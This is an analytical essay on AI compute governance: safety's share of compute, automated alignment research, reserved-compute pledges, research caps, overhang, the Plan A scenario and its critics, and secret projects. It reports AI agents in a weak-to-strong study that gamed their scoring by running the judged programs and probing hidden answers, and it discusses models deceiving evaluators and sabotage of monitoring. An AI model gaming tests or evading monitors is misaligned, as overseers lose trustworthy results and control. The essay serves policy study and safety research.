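Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes. If R&D made up 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, as it did in 2025, safety work got less than 4 percent of the total, or about $355 million in the third quarter. The AI Futures Project's 25 percent minimum would then increase safety compute about sevenfold while drastically cutting other research. A cap on all research compute would not guarantee safety work a minimum share.

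As IT之家 reports, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the effort that goes into it. Some safety projects need very little compute. Monitoring is probably an exception because the work grows with the number of AI agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026, of which its real-time system had blocked about 0.002 percent. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. AI models have to do nearly all the reading, which takes compute.

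Experiments on large models also take a lot of compute. Researchers may train a model to have a dangerous tendency so they can test whether their methods catch it. In felipecalerof's critical window, when models are close to having a dangerous ability, researchers would have to run such experiments on some of the most capable models available.

### Can AI do safety research?

The best-known evidence that it can is the Anthropic study in which Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23 percent. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small-scale version of a problem people may face with AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model judges which of two chat replies is better and makes many mistakes. A stronger model then has to learn the task from those flawed judgements. The score measures how much of its potential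 the stronger model reaches:

*gap recovered = (result with the method − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct answers − weak model's result)*

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75 percent recovers three quarters of the gap.

Both models were small, with about half a billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Even if all that money had gone to chips at $2 an hour, the project would have used only 9,000 chip-hours. A developer with a million chips could supply that in less than an hour with 1 percent of them.

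The conditions of the comparison favored the agents. The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the server that scored them, so they could adjust their methods to the test.

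Performance on other tasks is a fairer test of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding, and the coding figure was still double the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in maths but made the coding results worse.

Neither result shows that the methods help with models people use. When researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap. The method that recovered 97 percent may therefore never have been tested at full scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because they failed to draw out what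 the larger model knew, since they tried only one simple way of scoring its answers.

The agents also cheated. In maths, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

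Cheating may be harder to catch in safety research than in other research. If a method for making models better at coding only raises their test scores, customers will soon notice. But a method for keeping a model honest might seem to work until the model has a good reason to deceive people.

Safety research may also be harder to automate. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single score for agents to raise. It says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. If so, automation will speed up capabilities more than safety at first, which is a reason to limit automation. Anthropic hopes that better methods for learning from a weak supervisor could eventually be used to train agents to judge the fuzzier work.

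### What an equal cut would do

Slower safety research is not necessarily a problem if capabilities slow down even more, because researchers would then learn more about safety before AI reaches each new level of capability.

Gan's model gives a rough way to compare the two. In its main scenario, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it gets. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company can learn from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half also has square-root returns:

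*safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)*

Here safety learning equals 1 when safety research gets 5 percent of a company's compute. Gan doesn't consider cuts below 5 percent, but we can use the same formulas to estimate what would happen if both kinds of research had a tenth of the compute. Capability research would become 3.2 times slower and safety research only 1.5 times slower. If we ignore growth in the company's total compute, researchers would therefore learn about twice as much about safety before AI reached a given level.

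The result depends on how much of safety learning needs compute:

| Safety learning that needs compute | Slowdown in capabilities | Slowdown in safety research | Safety learning per step in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2-fold | None | 3.2 times as much |
| 50 percent | 3.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1 times as much |
| 75 percent | 3.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.5 times as much |
| All | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | The same |

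The 50 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real value. If safety research depended more strongly on compute than capability research does, an equal cut to both would leave researchers knowing less about safety at each level of capability.

Automation would probably make safety research more dependent on compute. Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment research back today, because they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, taking away some chips might not slow the research much now. But they also suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could do months of human research in hours, and those agents would need chips. The objection to an equal cut therefore becomes stronger as AI gets better at safety research, and so does the case for setting aside compute for that research.

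### Promises to reserve compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), committing "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the AI's work.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people at the centre of this effort. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who had co-led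 the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

The promise was also too vague to enforce. According to one of the sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. The promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI's capacity was growing so quickly that a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 would have been about 2 percent of its capacity two years later. The amount would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

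In 2024 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Safety funding set as a share of the budget would grow with the company, but the company could spend much of that money on salaries and still leave its safety researchers short of chips.

More recent figures are mostly measurements or proposals. Anthropic's 6 percent describes one week and doesn't commit the company to anything, and the White House accord's deadlines don't cover compute. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies promise a quarter of their compute for safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with further increases after that. The post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 and cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human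 experts, so the promise would take effect very late. ptd concedes that it would not be enough, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers. Auditing these reports could at least prevent another dispute like the one over OpenAI's promise, but auditors would still need to know what counts as safety research.

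### Publishing the results

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid that question with a rule that companies must publish the research they do with the compute reserved for safety. If a company used this compute to find a cheaper way to train models, its rivals would get the method too, so it would have a reason to do such work with its other compute. Auditors could then mainly check that the company had published everything.

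The minimum would start at around 5 percent of a company's compute, low enough that the group would accept it even if all of it went to capabilities. By default, the company would publish the results and code of every job, except for code that auditors had agreed in advance to keep secret, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Safety researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any progress on capabilities became public. Once the rules seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, the minimum could rise to about 25 percent. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

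The incentive is weaker than it seems because the company has to use this compute for something, so using it for capability research adds no expense. A published method can also help its inventor more than its rivals if it works best in large models and the inventor has the most chips.

Publication can also make safety research less useful. To study whether its newest model hides its intentions, a company might have to reveal how it trained the model. It could avoid this by studying an older or smaller model, but the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that results from small models may not carry over. Letting the company keep more of its code secret would make the experiments more relevant, but each exception could also hide an advance in capabilities. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

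Monitoring is an even worse fit. A company can publish a new monitoring method, but not the transcripts of agents doing secret research. If monitoring those agents did not count towards the 25 percent, the company might have to take the compute from the 5 percent left for ordinary research, which would give it a reason to monitor them less. Auditors could make an exception, but they would have to check that the monitoring was real.

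Even genuine safety research can improve capabilities. The group's projections allow for this by counting a fifth of the safety compute as ordinary research compute too. If the true proportion were half, a company that previously used 50 percent of its compute for ordinary research would still have the equivalent of 17.5 percent. The rule would then cut its effective research compute less than threefold, instead of fivefold. Starting at 5 percent would limit how much this weakened the rule while auditors determined the true proportion.

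### Auditors or rewards

The AI Futures Project also considers letting companies keep the results secret. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would adjust the minimum if those gains were large. Safety researchers could then experiment on the company's newest models and methods without helping its rivals. But auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, and they would know far less about the research than the company did.

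A November plan from the same group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would make that judgement easier. It counts any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if the work also improves safety. In the plan's example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects labelled as other research, to expose false labels. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

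*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defends a similar approach, arguing that counting harmless work as capability research is much more acceptable than missing work that speeds up AI. The drawback is that some valuable safety research would have to compete with ordinary research for a shrinking share of compute. The project with nine Claude agents would probably be an example, because a method that gets better performance from a strong model is also commercially useful.

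felipecalerof's higher cap for approved safety cases would reward results instead of reserving compute. Suppose a company's yearly cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and an approved case would add 2 × 10^26. If the safety research behind the case takes 10^26 FLOP, the company still comes out ahead by 10^26. If the research takes 3 × 10^26, the company is better off without it unless it has other reasons to make its models safer. The reward would therefore have to be large enough to pay for difficult safety research, yet small enough that the cap still slows progress.

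This approach could avoid spending a fixed share of compute on weak projects, and the company would not have to publish its methods. But companies would probably favour work that helps win the next approval over research that might pay off years later. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its own proposal for risk-based limits. A reserved share would let researchers keep working on long-term problems, so a government could use both approaches.

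### When to spend it

Reserving compute for safety also means taking it from something else. In Gan's main scenario, moving a unit of compute to safety research reduces the danger 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress also gives researchers more time. But taking it from capability research delays both better models and the extra compute customers could get once that research ends. Taking the compute from customers therefore sacrifices less for the same reduction in danger, if customers can use all the compute freed when capability research ends.

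The timing of safety research also matters, because early research reduces the danger for longer. Gan's scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover at full speed. The chance falls to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the value they would get from AI during the transition and safety research gets more of its compute early on. These figures follow from assumed risks and returns, so they are not forecasts.

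The recommendation to use compute early conflicts with a minimum that starts at 5 percent and rises to 25. Gan assumes that safety knowledge stays useful as AI improves and that a month of research produces as much knowledge at the start as near the end. If felipecalerof is right about the critical window, much of the compute should be used later. The AI Futures Project wants to start low for a more practical reason, to find out whether the publication rules work. A trial would not have to wait for more capable AI, and the group recommends starting one now.

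## What happens if rivals are not bound or the limit ends?

A limit on research compute doesn't stop companies from buying chips, and researchers outside the limit keep finding new methods. This unused potential, called an overhang, lets AI advance suddenly when the limit ends. If a government pauses large training runs, both chips and methods accumulate, so the first run after the pause can be bigger and better designed than any before it. A cap on research compute also slows the search for methods, so its overhang is mostly chips. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, for example, a developer would use 5 percent of its compute for ordinary research. If the rule ended, the developer could return to 50 percent almost immediately, which would give it ten times as much research compute even without the chips it had added in the meantime.

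### Why a short pause can gain nothing

The overhang strengthens felipecalerof's argument against short pauses before the critical window, the period when preparation helps most. Suppose capability rises by one point a month and the window runs from 12 to 24 points. If progress is 50 percent faster for the six months after a six-month pause, it recovers three of the six points lost.

| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Time inside |
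|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause starting now | Month 15 | Month 27 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause from month 10 | Month 17 | Month 27 | Just under 10 months |
| Six-month pause from month 18 | Month 12 | Month 28 | 16 months |
| Half speed until the window ends | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

The numbers are illustrative. The immediate pause gains no time in the window, and the pause from month 10 loses some because the catch-up happens within the window. A pause in the middle of the window helps, but a government would have to know that it was in the middle. A gradual limit can start early and continue through the whole window, so its timing matters less. felipecalerof still thinks a full pause could be right in some cases, such as when harm would arrive suddenly and without warning signs.

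A long limit gets harder to enforce as the overhang grows. Reaching the forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each has more to gain. Over five years or so, weaker demand for chips might slow hardware progress and shrink the overhang. The current chip shortage could also help, since chips no longer used for research would go to serving customers. However, a developer could move those chips back to research when the limit ended.

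### Davidson's objection to AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed debate about overhang concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Under the plan, companies publish all their AI research and keep building data centres, while the participating countries decide which new methods are too dangerous to use. The group recommends this plan but gives it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

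Tom Davidson objects that compute would keep growing under the plan, so if the deal failed, the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent would be faster. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would then be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

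The factor of five is uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the central estimate is that a tenfold cut in compute makes an explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Applying those values in reverse gives:

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12 | 150 |
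| 5 | 25 | 625 |
| 6 | 36 | 1,300 |
| 8 | 64 | 4,100 |

The figures in the last column are hard to believe. A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for a result, more chips will not shorten the wait. But Davidson's objection doesn't depend on the 600-fold figure, since even a 12-fold speed-up would compress a year into a month.

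Known methods would also accumulate, so a country that broke the deal could immediately use every method the others had published and banned. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might break the deal for fear that another would do so first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson says that if an explosion were coming anyway and were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of experiment compute would have prevented an explosion, the additional chips could remove the shortage and cause the explosion.

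### Mutual destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres somewhere China could easily seize or destroy them, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. The new chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new chips, which would return both to roughly the compute they had before. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that destroying data centres at these foreign sites would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes near an American city.

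Davidson doubts that countries could detect cheating fast enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, noticing it might take just as long, and the cheating country could copy its models and methods elsewhere before it lost its data centres. Kokotajlo expects quick detection because research clusters would publish their logs in real time, and rival companies and governments would be watching them. But this works only if the logs are genuine, and Davidson expects a cheater to sabotage the monitoring first, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems.

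Destroying the chips could also take too long. The cheating country might have troops ready to defend its data centres, or might have secretly disabled the shutdown codes. If a third power, such as Europe, also reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson's biggest worry is that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation keeps countries from launching nuclear weapons, but here it would keep them from punishing a cheater, because they would lose their own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since it would fall further behind the United States. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. If both lost their data centres, they would have to rely on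 chips in storage, and China has only a tenth as many of those as the United States. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval, but then a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to decide whether an AI project was dangerous, and they often disagree. A country that depended less on chips than its rival might also destroy both sides' compute to gain an advantage. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new method.

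Kokotajlo accepts that countries might not destroy the chips if they thought the danger was small. He wants the cost to be high so that nobody threatens to destroy them in a trade dispute. He argues that even if the deal failed, the world would have had several more years to prepare. Davidson argues that a faster intelligence explosion when the limit ended could outweigh that benefit.

### Freezing hardware instead

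Davidson's alternative would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this deal failed, companies would first have to build more chips, which takes time. The cap design it most resembles is a limit on installed chips.

Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but gives several arguments for letting compute grow. The most important is that safer AI may be less efficient. A model that reasons in words people can read might need ten times as much compute as one that reasons in numbers people can't interpret. If compute grows tenfold in a year or two, that growth offsets the extra compute needed. With a fixed stock of chips, choosing the readable model would make progress ten times slower. Also, if a deal fails, countries can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of a method.

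Davidson leans towards starting with software because it is easier to change course later. If software progress proved too dangerous, countries could switch to adding chips. If they started with chips and found that mutual destruction didn't work, they would have to tear down expensive data centres and factories. He is not sure which approach is safer overall. The AI Futures Project is open to a version of its plan that limits compute, partly because it would be easier to enforce. In the online discussion of the scenario, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on the chip supply would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

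### Could the United States slow down alone?

If a limit applied only to American companies, Chinese companies could catch up before it ended. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies use American methods and train on the output of American models.

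These estimates imply that China would progress at one third to two thirds of the current American pace without new American advances to copy. If that pace stayed constant, China would catch up after:

| American pace | If the lead is 4 months | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 12 months |
| One sixth of the current pace | 24 months | 16 months |
| Half of the current pace | Never | 48 months |

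The larger lead disappears sooner in the second and third rows because China must progress faster to close it in a year. The real times would probably be shorter, since a slower American industry would still produce some advances for China to copy, and China could automate its own research. Still, a moderate slowdown might last much longer than a complete stop.

Kokotajlo goes further and argues that slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow China's. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the leading American companies, so their discoveries soon reach China. The AI Futures Project adds that a slowdown would give these companies time to improve security. If they did, the United States could have a larger lead when AI surpassed people than if it had raced ahead and China had stolen its best models. The United States could also speed up again if China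 were about to overtake it.

This argument is strongest if companies use the time to improve security. It also conflicts with the publication rule in Plan A, which would give China every American method. Davidson worries that the plan would bring China close to the United States in both compute and methods, making it more likely to win a race if the deal failed. He fears this could lead to a single global dictator, although he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. If the limit applied only in the United States, the AI Futures Project would require only safety research to be published.

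Sceptics also question whether China will fall behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months but leaves open whether it will grow. China produces more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States, and it may not believe that a short lead in AI would be decisive. If so, it has little reason to accept an invasive agreement. In a reply to the critique, one of the scenario's authors concedes that this would weaken the case that China would want a deal, but says it would give the United States more reason to want one.

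According to the AI Futures Project, a unilateral slowdown can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Based on the calculations above, a partial slowdown might last somewhat longer, but only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American advances.

### Caps that bind only the leaders

Followers can also catch up within one country. Suppose the leading company uses 100 units of compute for research and a smaller rival uses 20. A cap of 50 immediately halves the leader's research compute but doesn't yet affect the rival. If the rival doubles its research compute every year, it reaches the cap in about 16 months, and the leader's fivefold advantage is gone. Without the cap, the leader would have kept that advantage if both had grown at the same rate.

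The leader would still have its accumulated methods, but rivals can copy many of them. felipecalerof notes that published research and leaks between companies might keep AI progressing quickly even under a cap on each company, so a government might also have to cap the whole industry's research compute.

Letting rivals catch up reduces some risks and increases others. If several companies are equally advanced, no single one can use a large lead to gain power over the rest, which is why Plan A lets others reach the frontier. But a company with no lead would fall behind if it delayed a dangerous model to improve its safeguards. If the limit ended, more companies would also be able to start an intelligence explosion.

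### Secret projects

Even a limit that covered every country would miss chips that governments didn't know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Kokotajlo thinks smuggling could prevent an agreement even if both sides wanted one, because China could not show where its chips were if it didn't know their locations itself.

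The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips through sales records and visits to large data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. A secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

That small share could still be a lot of chips. A commenter on the plan quotes the group's median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only slightly more at the end of 2025. So a secret project might have nearly as much compute as a leading developer had then, and it could start with better methods.

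Kokotajlo says that people who fear secret projects should worry even more about the companies working in the open. His group's central estimate is that research is 36 times slower with a hundredth of the compute. If a secret project with 1 percent of a company's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the company could get there in about three weeks. But if large companies need years, the secret project should need decades. The comparison assumes that both have the same methods and that compute matters equally at both scales.

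The risk of secret projects is another reason Plan A lets compute grow. If a secret project had 1 percent of the world's chips and could not get more, 100-fold growth elsewhere would reduce its share to 0.01 percent. If everyone stopped building chips, its share would stay at 1 percent, and it could use any new method that leaked. But the same 100-fold growth makes a failure of the deal more dangerous, because it would then produce Davidson's 25-fold speed-up.

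### The shrinking reach of compute controls

Algorithmic progress gradually makes small stocks of chips more dangerous. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI through compute because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. He cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the length of the run stays the same, the number of chips needed falls as follows:

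| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 5 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 3 |

The MIRI draft agreement would leave clusters of up to sixteen chips unregistered. The faster rates are probably too high for clusters this small, because many of the most valuable methods work best in large models. Nobody knows whether that pattern will continue, and a new design that suited small clusters could shorten these times a lot.

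Even if dangerous models remain hard to train, they may be easy to run. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The best open models take up about a terabyte, so a stolen model of that size would be easy to copy, and no one could prove that every copy was gone. If such a model could do AI research, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Limits on human researchers would also become much less effective.

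A cap on research compute would slow this decline to the extent that the capped companies discover the new methods, but people elsewhere could still discover and publish others. Some readers of Plan A therefore want governments to restrict the publication of new methods, the opposite of the plan's rule. The AI Futures Project replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another commenter warns that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other being able to tell.

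Barnett recommends acting before dangerous models exist, because nobody knows when controls will stop working. He would have governments track existing chips, require new ones to prove their location, and encourage small buyers to rent compute from large data centres instead of owning it. These steps cost relatively little and preserve the option of imposing limits later. Alexander argues that an agreement has to achieve its aims within a few decades, because rivals could no longer check each other's compliance once a university could train a dangerous model on its own computers.
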